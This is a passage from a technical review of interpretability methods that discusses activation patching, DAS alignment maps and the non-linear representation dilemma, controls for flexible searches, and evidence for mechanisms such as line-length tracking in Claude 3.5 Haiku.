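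They also ran the test in reverse, searching for activations that would produce a smooth sequence of natural outputs and comparing the resulting path with the fitted curve. The output distance in the table is the total distance between the model's outputs and natural ones along the path. The last two columns give R², which is 1 for a path that follows the curve exactly.

| Task | Output distance, straight line | Output distance, curve | Match to curve, straight line | Match to curve, path found from outputs |
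|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.77 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.75 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 | 0.23 | 0.78 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 | 0.24 | 0.47 |

This is good evidence that the curve matters for these outputs. It doesn't show that the curve is the only way to produce them, because the reverse search was limited to the first 32 principal components. The tasks were also unusually convenient, since the researchers knew the order of the answers in advance and the model's output was the concept itself rather than something computed from it.

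*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) finds a similar problem with straight-line steering when a model's prediction is a bell-shaped distribution over numbers. Moving the mean from 300 to 500 along a straight line made the distribution too wide, while following the curve roughly preserved its width. Other methods try to learn from data which activations are natural. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) does this without labels, and *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) trains a diffusion model on activations and uses it to keep steered activations close to natural ones. Both methods keep activations natural where the intervention takes place, but Liu and Chen's results suggest this is not enough to rule out a wrong mechanism.

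Patching several components together can also move an activation from one part of a curve to another. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* describes an intervention on a prompt whose current line was 42 characters long. The researchers replaced the activation with the average for a different character count, but only within the six-dimensional principal subspace of the per-count averages, at three early layers and the last two tokens. This was enough to change where the model broke the line.

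Sometimes the network doesn't need the curve. Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, asked Qwen2.5 7B for the larger of two numbers. The numbers lay along a curve in a plot of the first and third principal components, but patching a single direction was enough to change the model's choice. For example, patching the first number from the pair (60, 10) into the pair (3, 10) made the model answer 3, because the patch changed which position the model treated as holding the larger number.

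The model then brings the two numbers together at the second number's token, each along its own direction. Moving activations around the plane of these two directions changed the model's answers predictably. For this computation, leaving the curve seems harmless as long as the position in the plane is right. Hindupur and colleagues found the second number's direction with principal component analysis, as the top component of the layer 13 residual stream, but they needed DAS to find the first number's.

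## Can a flexible search find structure that is not there?

DAS trains a subspace to produce the effect that the experiment then reports, so part of that effect may come from the search itself. Makelov and colleagues found a direction that lowered the logit difference in an MLP layer with random weights. A more flexible search makes such effects easier to find. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under mild assumptions, a perfect result always exists if nothing limits the search.

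### A theorem about unrestricted maps

The rotation that DAS learns is an example of an alignment map, an invertible function that gives each activation new coordinates. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this function to be linear, so Sutter and colleagues allow any invertible function φ. To patch a base activation a with a source activation s, the experimenter copies the chosen coordinates from φ(s) into φ(a), then applies the inverse of φ.

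Take any algorithm that solves a task. Sutter and colleagues prove that some alignment map gives a perfect match between it and the network, with an IIA of 100%, under five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of texts and digital images.
2. At every layer, different inputs give different activations.
3. At every layer, each possible output has at least one activation that leads to it.
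4. The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron, in the right order, with a neuron to spare in every layer.
5. The network solves the task.

The second assumption is realistic. Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding, a transformer with random initial weights almost surely meets it. In a small trained network, they found no two identical activations among 1.28 million inputs. The third assumption can fail in language models, because the final matrix may prevent some tokens from ever being the most likely.

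### Why a perfect map exists

A task with four inputs is enough to show the idea. Suppose a network computes "p and q", and its activations at some layer differ for all four inputs. Let the map give them these new coordinates:

| p | q | New coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| false | false | (1, 1) |
| false | true | (2, 2) |
| true | false | (3, 3) |
| true | true | (4, 4) |

Either coordinate alone identifies the input. If the first coordinate stands for the algorithm's variable, patching it from the third input into the second gives (3, 2). No input has this pair of coordinates, so the experimenter can freely choose which activation the inverse map assigns to it.

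One algorithm stores p and then combines it with q. It predicts "true" after the swap because p is true in the source and q is true in the base. The experimenter can therefore map (3, 2) to any activation for which the network outputs "true".

Another algorithm stores whether p and q are equal, and outputs "true" if they are equal and p is true. It predicts "false" after the same swap, because p and q differ in the source. To match this prediction, the experimenter can send (3, 2) to an activation that gives "false". The other 11 new combinations work the same way, so both algorithms can have an IIA of 100% on the same network even though they predict different outputs for this swap.

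The map is a lookup table that encodes the algorithm. The network only has to give each input a different activation and be able to produce both answers. The full proof extends this to infinitely many inputs. A single real number can identify any one of countably many activations, so each coordinate can still identify the whole activation. If an activation clearly leads to some output, all nearby activations lead to the same output, which leaves enough unused activations to keep the map invertible. In this construction, every new combination becomes an activation that no input produces.

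The fifth assumption matters only when the swap recreates an ordinary activation, such as when the base and source are the same input. The map can't change the output in that case, so the network itself must give the right answer. For other swaps, the map could supply the answer even if the network can't do the task.

### Matching an algorithm to a random network

Sutter and colleagues confirmed this in experiments that compared linear maps with non-linear maps built from reversible residual networks, which are invertible by design.

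One experiment used a three-layer network with 16 neurons per layer, trained on the hierarchical equality task. With linear maps, the IIA for the two comparisons fell sharply in the third layer, as in the original DAS experiments. With non-linear maps, it was nearly perfect in every layer. The original finding about where the network encodes the two comparisons therefore depends on using linear maps.

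They then applied the same method to untrained networks with random weights. In the best of five runs, the most complex map reached an IIA of over 80% in the first layer, compared with 50% for guessing. Each of the two variables had eight dimensions, so together they filled the layer.

For the indirect object task, the hypothesised variable was the order of the names. Sutter and colleagues patched half the dimensions of the middle layer in four Pythia models, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Non-linear maps reached a perfect IIA in all four when the weights were random. After training, only the two larger models could do the task. In the two smaller models, the maps still partly matched the algorithm, but with a lower IIA than when the weights were random. Sutter and colleagues suggest that the activations of small models bunch together late in training, which makes the information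 harder for the map to extract.

The 410-million-parameter model began to do the task at around step 3,000 of training. A non-linear map with eight layers was nearly perfect at every stage, including before training. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only later, and linear maps came close only in the fully trained model. Training had made the order of the names accessible to simpler maps, but this can't be seen from the score of the most flexible map.

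Failed searches were also hard to interpret. In the random 31-million-parameter model, the map's loss stayed flat from about step 4,000 to step 6,000 and then dropped suddenly. A researcher who stopped at step 5,000 would have concluded that the algorithm didn't fit.

### The non-linear representation dilemma

Sutter and colleagues also tested networks whose algorithm they knew. The task was to compute

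(a = b and c = d) or (c = d and e = f)

One algorithm works out the two bracketed statements and then applies "or". The other works out "c = d" and "a = b or e = f" separately and then applies "and". The researchers trained one network to hold the first algorithm's variables in its second layer, and another to hold those of the second algorithm.

Linear maps identified the correct algorithm in both networks. In the first, IIA was 100% for the correct algorithm and about 75% for the wrong one. In the second, it was 100% and about 65%. With non-linear maps, the difference almost disappeared in the first network and disappeared completely in the second.

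This is good evidence that too much flexibility makes the test uninformative. But it doesn't show that linear maps are always the right choice, because training had placed each variable on its own set of neurons, where a linear map can easily find it. A network trained without that constraint might store a variable in a way that no linear map can isolate. A search restricted to linear maps could then miss real structure, while an unrestricted search can match the network to any algorithm. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma.

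Csordás and colleagues found such a non-linear code in 2024, in small recurrent networks that they had trained to repeat sequences of symbols. The direction of a vector encodes which symbol it is, and its size encodes the symbol's position. Suppose the first symbol has size 1 and the second has size 0.1. With a and b as the directions for A and B, the activations are:

- A, A: 1.1a
- A, B: a + 0.1b
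- B, A: b + 0.1a

Suppose the base is "A, A" and we try to patch only the second symbol. With "A, B" as the source, the second symbol should change, and the source and base activations differ by 0.1(b − a). With "B, A" as the source, the second symbol should stay the same, but the activations differ by b − a, which is in the same direction. A linear patch that transfers the first difference must also transfer the second, so no subspace holds the second symbol alone.

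Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) report in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that nobody had found a causal variable with a non-linear code in a large pretrained language model. Linear maps are therefore a reasonable default for such models, though the lack of non-linear examples may be partly because researchers have rarely looked for them.

Even linear maps may partly learn the task themselves. Sutter and colleagues suggest this because the maps' IIA on the indirect object task was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy. They lean towards linear maps but acknowledge that they can't justify this formally. Where there is no good reason to expect a linear code, they recommend weighing a map's accuracy against its complexity. Researchers had the same debate about probes and never settled it.

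### Existence and generalisation

The theorem shows only that a suitable map exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that a learned map would work on new inputs.

Sutter and colleagues encountered this problem on the equality task. One algorithm for the task uses the identity of the first object as its variable, and by the theorem it too should have a perfect map. But IIA on new pairs stayed near 50% even with non-linear maps. A map trained on 1,000 examples reached over 99% on those examples, but with 1.28 million it did not exceed 55% even on the training examples. The map was large enough to memorise a small dataset but probably too small to represent the complicated function that the proof constructs.

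The indirect object results also depend on whether the training and test data share names. In the main experiments, the two sets shared names but no sentences. Sutter and colleagues repeated the test on the 410-million-parameter model with separate names for training and testing. The non-linear map no longer worked when the model's weights were random. In the trained model, it still worked perfectly, and the linear map still did reasonably well.

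So the match with the random network seems to have relied on familiar names. A random network gives different names different activations, and a flexible map can learn what to do with each name. This experiment covers only one layer of one model, but it shows that testing on new sentences is not strict enough when they reuse the same names.

### Replies to the theorem

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and compare it to an older argument by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that implementing a computation is trivial if it only requires some mapping between physical states and program states. Geiger and colleagues are still willing to say that a network implements any algorithm with a perfect map, because the map lets an experimenter control the output in the way the algorithm predicts. But they don't think every such algorithm explains the network's behaviour, because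 a good explanation should also predict what happens on new inputs.

They give the example of a child who can judge whether two shapes match in the same way that two faces do. If the child compares each pair and then compares the results, they should also succeed when arrows replace the faces, provided they can tell up from down. A mapping unrelated to how the child thinks gives little reason to expect that success.

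The experiment with new names supports their view, since generalisation to those names distinguished the trained network from the random one when IIA on familiar names did not. But they don't specify how different the new inputs must be, and they expect the right restrictions on maps to vary between systems and tasks.

Sutter and colleagues also cite *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) as a response to earlier criticisms of causal abstraction. They cite it for the point that whether a patch produces an "illusion" depends on how one defines causality. The paper appeared before their theorem, so it is not a reply to the theorem.

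Jørgensen and colleagues ask how an experiment could prove a causal model wrong. In their example, Sofia believes that A causes B. Omar does something that sets B to 5, and A changes too. This seems to count against Sofia's belief, because changing B alone shouldn't affect A. She answers that Omar must also have intervened on A. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this kind of reasoning is circular. If an action counts as an intervention on B only when it has the effects that the model predicts, no experiment can refute a model that fits the data collected without interventions.

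An unrestricted search for an alignment map has a similar weakness. It looks for any change to the activation that produces the predicted output, and the researcher then treats that change as an intervention on the variable. The result can count against the hypothesis only if the researcher fixes the map before testing it on cases not used to choose it.

### Several explanations can pass the same test

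Restricting the maps doesn't guarantee a single answer either. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studied networks small enough to search very thoroughly. One of them had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one input is true.

They took two algorithms for this function and, without rotating the activations, looked for groups of neurons that could represent each algorithm's variables. They found 159 minimal mappings with an IIA of 100%, including some for each algorithm, so IIA could not determine which algorithm the network used or where its variables were. They also searched in the opposite direction, starting from parts of the network, and found 85 subnetworks that each computed the function perfectly on their own. On average, the neurons of each subnetwork could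 be interpreted as logic gates in 536 ways.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one perfect mapping. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of mappings, but using more than four functions did not clearly reduce it further.

A function with only four distinct inputs barely constrains its explanations, so these counts don't carry over to language models. Méloux and colleagues also count two locations for the same algorithm as conflicting explanations, although a network could hold copies of a variable in more than one place. But the problem extends beyond toy networks. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes in its formal framework that the maps between a given network and algorithm are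 generally not unique. Similarly, *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that agreement between a network and an algorithm under every matching intervention need not determine where each variable is.

Méloux and colleagues suggest that this may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control a network, since several explanations can work equally well for that purpose. It matters much more for the claim that a network uses one particular subspace.

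### Controls for a flexible search

One control is to run the same search on a network with random weights, using the same kind of map, the same number of dimensions and the same data. If the score is as high as in the trained network, the search's success doesn't depend on anything the network learned. On the indirect object task with familiar names, the eight-layer map fails this check and the linear map passes it.

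Another control keeps the trained network but makes the required outputs arbitrary. If the real task is to choose "is" after a singular subject and "are" after a plural one, the control might require "seven" and "yellow" instead. Training would not have taught the model to link these words to grammatical number, so a high score on the control reflects the power of the search. Hewitt and Liang introduced such control tasks for probes in 2019, and the grammar benchmark CausalGym uses them for patching.

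A direction with a high control score may still be related to number. DAS could combine a direction that separates singular from plural with another that makes "yellow" more likely, much as it can combine a disconnected direction with a dormant one. Comparing the real and control scores is therefore more informative than looking at either score alone.

Limiting the number of dimensions also helps. Choosing a k-dimensional subspace of an n-dimensional space means setting k(n − k) independent numbers. In GPT-2 Small's residual stream, where n = 768, this is 767 for a single direction, 45,056 for 64 dimensions and 147,456 for 384. The count is highest when k is half of n, the share that Sutter and colleagues patched in the Pythia models. But keeping the subspace small isn't enough, since the patch that worked in a random MLP layer used only one direction.

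### What principal components avoid, and what they don't

Principal component analysis doesn't use the network's output, so it can't adjust its directions to produce the predicted answer. If a researcher decides in advance which components to patch and where, the output can contradict the hypothesis, even on the inputs used to compute the components. A DAS direction is fitted to the outputs on its training pairs, so only new pairs provide a comparable test.

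This advantage is easy to lose, because the researcher still chooses the texts, the layer, the token and the number of components. Patching each of the top 10 components at 12 layers and 15 token positions makes 1,800 tests. If each test has a 5% chance of passing by luck, about 90 will pass even if none of the components matters.

Choosing combinations of components gives even more freedom, since there are about 10 billion ways to choose 10 components from the top 50. *MIB* chooses components with a mask, which reintroduces training on the network's output. The mask is much less flexible than DAS with a large subspace, but it needs the same controls. The researcher should choose the components on one set of inputs, measure their effect on another, and repeat the whole selection in a network with random weights.

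## What evidence would make a principal subspace part of a mechanism?

A subspace can pass the controls for a flexible search while its role in the network remains unknown. A mechanistic claim is a claim about that role. It names:

- the components that write to the subspace
- the variable that the subspace encodes
- the later components that read it
- the steps by which those components turn it into an effect on the output

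This is close to how philosophers of science describe mechanisms. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) cites William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen's definition, in which a mechanism performs its function through its parts, what the parts do, and how they are organised. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) adds that the search for a mechanism typically begins with a careful description of the phenomenon. For example, explaining how GPT-2 Small picks the right name also requires knowing when it picks the wrong one.

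Three weaker claims can be true of a subspace that is not part of a mechanism: a probe can decode a variable from it, patching it steers the output (as in GPT-2 Small's layer 8 MLP), and deleting it impairs the network's performance.

### A direction for the order of names

Makelov and colleagues contrast their MLP direction with one for which they can specify all four parts of the claim. They used DAS to find this second direction in GPT-2 Small's residual stream after layer 8, at the last token of sentences from the indirect object task. This point lies between the S-Inhibition heads, which write the signal about the order of the names, and the main Name Mover heads, which read it.

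They also computed a direction without using the model's answers. For three Name Mover heads, they took the difference between the attention scores on the two names and found the residual stream direction to which this difference is most sensitive. Its cosine with the DAS direction is 0.78, whereas the cosine between two random directions in 768 dimensions typically has an absolute value of about 0.04.

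The next step was a version of the rowspace test. The query matrices of the three heads have 3 × 64 = 192 rows, so these queries respond only to a 192-dimensional subspace of the 768-dimensional stream. The DAS direction's projection onto that subspace has 91% of the direction's length, compared with about 50% for a random direction. The table shows how much of the logit difference each patch removed (FLDD) and how often it changed the answer.

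| What is patched | FLDD | Interchange accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DAS direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its part that the Name Mover queries read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Its remaining part | 13.9% | 0.4% |
| Direction computed from the Name Movers' attention | 111.5% | 45.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

Most of the effect remains when the patch covers only the part that the heads read, unlike in the MLP layer. The result also holds for a 100-dimensional subspace of the residual stream. Splitting its basis vectors into read and unread parts, then patching all the parts together, left the FLDD at about 200%.

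This test requires a hypothesis about which components read the subspace. Makelov and colleagues could not use the query matrices of all later heads, because together those read every direction in the residual stream. They chose the three heads based on earlier work on the circuit. Other heads, such as the backup Name Movers, may also read the DAS direction, which could explain why it has a larger effect than the direction computed from the three heads alone.

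The components that write to a subspace are easier to check, because the residual stream is a sum and we can calculate how much each component adds along any direction. Makelov and colleagues did this for every attention head and MLP layer at the last token. The S-Inhibition heads were the only heads whose contribution depended on the order of the names. Patching the MLP direction also pushes the stream in nearly this direction, but the MLP layer doesn't write the signal there when it runs normally on the task. Checking which components write the signal distinguishes the two patches, even though both push the model towards the wrong name.

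Patching the residual stream also makes a hidden route less likely, because it replaces the original signal at the patched token, though later layers can still take information from other tokens. The patch in the MLP layer added a new signal beside the original one, which still passed through the residual stream.

The least certain part of the claim is what the direction encodes outside this task. Makelov and colleagues examined passages of web text with unusually high or low values along the direction, but these examples don't measure how often the order of two names explains the value.

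### How a model tracks the length of a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* makes a more ambitious claim about principal subspaces in Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. In text with a fixed line width, the model must start a new line when the next word won't fit. In the main example, the current line has 42 characters, the limit is 50, and the next word is "aluminum".

The researchers tried probing and patching before principal component analysis. They made little progress, partly because they trained probes for the wrong quantities, such as a mixture of position and line width. They then found sparse features that were active for particular ranges of the character count. The ranges overlapped, which suggested that the features marked out a continuous curve.

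They then averaged the layer 2 residual stream for each count from 1 to 150 and computed the principal components of the averages. The first six components explained 95% of the variance between the averages, which is not the same as 95% of the variance of the activations. The averages formed a twisting curve. A probe would not have revealed this curve, because a single linear direction predicted the count with an R² of 0.985.

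The proposed mechanism depends on the curve. Suppose a count of i lies at angle iα on a circle, and a line width of k lies at angle kα. If an attention head rotates one of the two by εα and takes their dot product, the score is

cos((k − i − ε)α)

Over less than a full turn, the score is highest when the line is ε characters short of its limit. With only one dimension, the score would be proportional to i × k, so it would keep rising as the line grew and have no peak near the limit. The model's curve is more complicated than a circle, but the same argument applies.

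Several "boundary heads" seem to work this way. In the residual stream, the directions for character count and line width have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. One head's query and key matrices raise this to nearly 1 for widths slightly greater than the count. The offset between width and count differs across heads, and their combined output traces a curve for the number of characters remaining.

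The evidence for the whole account is a mixture of interventions and geometric analysis:

| Step in the account | Evidence | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads in the first two layers write the count | The outputs of 11 heads predict the count with an R² of 0.97 | Decoding |
| Later computation uses the count | Deleting the subspace mainly harms line-break predictions; substituting another count moves the break | Intervention |
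| Boundary heads compare the count with the line width | The heads' weights align the two curves at an offset | Geometric analysis |
| Later computation uses the characters remaining | The same two interventions, in a two-dimensional subspace | Intervention |
| The model compares the characters remaining with the length of the next word | The two vary along nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate "fits" from "doesn't fit" | Geometric analysis |

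The interventions give good evidence that the model uses both subspaces. The account of how one leads to the other relies more on the weights and geometry than on interventions. On real text, the flat boundary ranked a position that needed a line break above one that didn't 91% of the time, and the researchers think the final decision involves more than they found. They also left open how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines.

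In their most distinctive test, the researchers changed the text instead of the activations. Some of the heads involved in counting attend to the previous line break. In listings of code changes, the researchers saw these heads attend to "@@" instead. When they inserted "@@" into the aluminum example without changing the length of the line, the heads attended to both the "@@" and the line break, and the model no longer predicted the new line as before.

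They then tried 180 pairs of characters. Most pairs left the line break as the top prediction. The few that disrupted this prediction were mostly symbols from code, and pairs that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to disrupt it more. This evidence about the heads is correlational, but the researchers predicted the effect of "@@" from the mechanism before they tested it.

### Components that fail on new inputs

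A small set of components can reproduce a network's behaviour on familiar inputs and still omit something the network uses on other inputs. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, using two-layer transformers trained on strings of brackets with 20 bracket types and nesting up to ten deep.

The second layer's attention head finds the most recent open bracket. Friedman and colleagues collected its keys and queries on 1,000 training strings and applied singular value decomposition, which is closely related to principal component analysis. They then ran the network with the keys and queries projected onto the first few dimensions.

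With four dimensions, the simplified network gave the same answer as the original nearly 100% of the time on new strings whose pattern of opening and closing had occurred in training. On patterns absent from training, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified network often gave different answers. A version with eight dimensions also failed on some strings nested 11 or 12 deep that the original handled correctly.

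The leading dimensions seem to capture coarse features, such as whether a bracket's depth is odd or even. These features may be enough for the head to find the right bracket in an easy string, but in a harder one it also needs finer distinctions that account for less of the variance.

Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in four-layer models trained to predict the next character of Java code. Simplifying one head at a time changed more predictions in unfamiliar programming languages than in Java. The worst case was a head that helps copy a word from earlier in the code. When this head was reduced to 16 of its 64 dimensions, the model repeated its original correct prediction for such words 75% of the time in Java, but as little as 61% of the time in the other languages. They found no clear gap for Java code with deeper nesting, perhaps because other cues in real code also help predict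 the right bracket.

Computing the principal components on more varied data might close some of these gaps, but the method would still give a low rank to any feature that varies little in that data. The models were also small, and the experiments simplified only one model component at a time. Even so, a match on familiar inputs can't show that the components left out of a principal subspace are unimportant.

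### Removing the other parts in any combination

To show that the other parts don't matter, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter test than removing them all at once. For a given input, removing any combination of the supposedly unimportant parts, completely or partly, should not change the output.

Suppose one part adds 5 to a logit and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so both would seem unimportant in an all-at-once test. Removing only one changes the logit by 5, so both count as important under the stricter test.

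The stricter test also excludes explanations that are effectively lookup tables. Someone could invent a separate part for every training input, each of which gives the right output when it is the only one left. These parts would pass the all-at-once test even though they had nothing to do with how the network works, but they would generally fail once parts invented for other inputs were left in place. If two inputs have explanations that pass the stricter test, a network that keeps the important parts of both should still give the right output for each. This would let researchers combine explanations of single inputs into an account of the whole network.

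Bushnaq and colleagues split the weight matrices, rather than the activations, of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into simple parts that each read one direction and write another. About 10,000 parts were in use, and an average of 205 of them counted as important at each token.

There are too many combinations to try them all, so they tested random ones and also searched for the most damaging. They measured the damage by the KL divergence between the two sets of predictions, which is zero if the predictions are identical. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of search, 3.8 after 80 steps, and 40 after 320 steps, so the decomposition fails by their own strict standard.

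Bushnaq and colleagues don't think perfect robustness to removing components should be required, because an adversary can choose removals whose tiny effects add up. Suppose 762 components each raise or lower a logit by 0.05, in equal numbers. Removing a random half of them would typically change the logit by less than 1, but removing only those that raise it would lower it by 19. They suggest requiring enough robustness for the combinations researchers are likely to use in practice, but acknowledge that this isn't a fully satisfying answer.

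The same idea helps with the earlier dispute about axes. In the toy network with hidden vector (x, 0, x) and output 2h₂ + h₃, removing h₁, h₂ or both leaves the output at x, so only h₃ is important. On the axes that Wu and colleagues proposed, removing (1, 1, 0)/√2 gives an output of 0, removing (−1, 1, 0)/√2 gives 2x, and removing both gives x, so all three parts are important. If we prefer explanations with few important parts, we should therefore prefer the original axes to these. That preference doesn't rule out the other set of axes, d₁, d₂ and d₃, on which only d₁ is important.

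### Six tests for a three-component finding

Suppose a researcher gives a model prompts such as "In Oslo it is 3 o'clock. Five hours later it will be" and records the residual stream at the token "3" in a middle layer. The first three principal components explain 60% of the variance, and the average activations for the twelve hours form a loop. The researcher hypothesizes that these components encode the hour and that later attention heads carry it to the end of the prompt, where the model adds the interval.

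Barez and colleagues recommend settling the layer, the behaviour and the criteria for success before any tests. They also recommend comparing the result with baselines such as random directions, single neurons and probes. They warn that the thresholds for success may have no theoretical basis, so it is better to report the size of each effect than just a pass or fail. The tests could then run in this order:

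1. **Natural variation.** On fresh prompts, the three coordinates should change with the hour and stay roughly the same when only the city changes. If they don't, the loop came from some other difference between the prompts, and a patch would have no hour to transfer. Success rules out a pattern produced by a few extreme activations or by the choice of examples.

2. **Deletion with matched controls.** Removing the components should hurt answers about time more than an equally large disturbance elsewhere. If it doesn't, the model may not need them, or it may have another copy of the hour. Failure here weakens the claim but doesn't refute it. Success rules out general damage as the explanation.

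3. **Graded patches with predicted outputs.** Take 7 o'clock from a source prompt that asks about two hours later, and patch it into the Oslo prompt. The answer should be 12, which is neither the base answer (8) nor the source answer (9). Substituting the averages for 4, 5 and 6 o'clock should give 9, 10 and 11. If the answers are erratic, the components may hold only part of the hour, or the patch may have put the network in a state it never reaches. Success rules out a patch that merely favours one answer or copies the source's.

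4. **Unaffected behaviours.** After the patch, the model should still name Oslo when asked for the city, and still give five hours as the interval. If the city changes too, the components carry more than the hour, and the claim needs a narrower subspace. Success rules out a patch that transfers the whole context.

5. **Writers and readers.** The researcher calculates which earlier components add to the three coordinates in a way that depends on the hour. Blocking those contributions should change the answer. Next, the researcher repeats the patch while holding the inputs of the proposed readers at their unpatched values, which should remove its effect. If the effect remains, the patch works through some other route, possibly a dormant one. Success at both ends rules out a dormant route as the main explanation.

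6. **New data.** With the components fixed, the researcher repeats the patches on new cities and wordings, and on hours written as words. If they work for "3" but not for "three", the claim covers only numerals. Success rules out components that fit only the original prompts. If the researcher chose the components by their effect, a network with random weights should also go through the same selection.

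A weak result in the third test could also come from the choice of token. Layers before the patch may have already copied the hour from "3" to later tokens. Patching those tokens as well would show whether this is the reason.

### Is predictive control enough?

Suppose the patches work and generalise, but the researcher can't find the components that write to the subspace and read from it. The researcher can still set the hour and predict the model's answer, but philosophers and interpretability researchers disagree about whether this amounts to an explanation.

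Geiger and colleagues give reasons to think it can, drawing on the philosopher James Woodward, for whom explaining an outcome means finding what makes a difference to it. A good explanation lets us work out what would have happened if things had been different and, at least in principle, gives us some control over the outcome. An algorithm with a variable for the hour could do this without any reference to attention heads, much as we can explain a pocket calculator's arithmetic without describing its transistors.

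A definition like Bechtel and Abrahamsen's is stricter because it requires the parts and their organisation. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) also sets a higher standard, defining the field as the study of explanations that are about the model itself, causal-mechanistic, falsifiable and "ontic", a philosopher's term for explanations that refer to things that really exist in the system. Control alone does not show that a part has a normal role, since the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 gives control in the toy network without having one.

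Someone who follows Woodward can reply that an explanation based on this direction fails because it gives the wrong answer to another what-if question. If (1, 1, 0)/√2 carried the signal, patching h₁ and h₂ together should transfer it too, but it doesn't. The two views become more similar as the range of interventions grows, since questions about writers and readers are also what-if questions. The views still differ on whether an explanation has to answer them. Méloux and colleagues, who found many algorithms and locations that passed the same causal test, refer to a framework that requires several complementary kinds of evidence.

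Naming the parts is also hard because, as *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* points out, neurons and attention heads often don't correspond to distinct functions. Bushnaq and colleagues found attention computations spread over several heads, and they note in a footnote that one must first accept that such mechanisms exist at all in networks larger than toy models. The writers and readers in a good explanation may therefore be parts of several heads rather than whole heads.

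The line-length study shows that knowing the parts of a mechanism can help researchers predict effects that they could not predict from control alone. Patching the six-dimensional subspace changes where Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks a line, but that result gives no reason to expect "@@" to disrupt the model's count. The researchers could expect the disruption only because they knew which heads did the counting.
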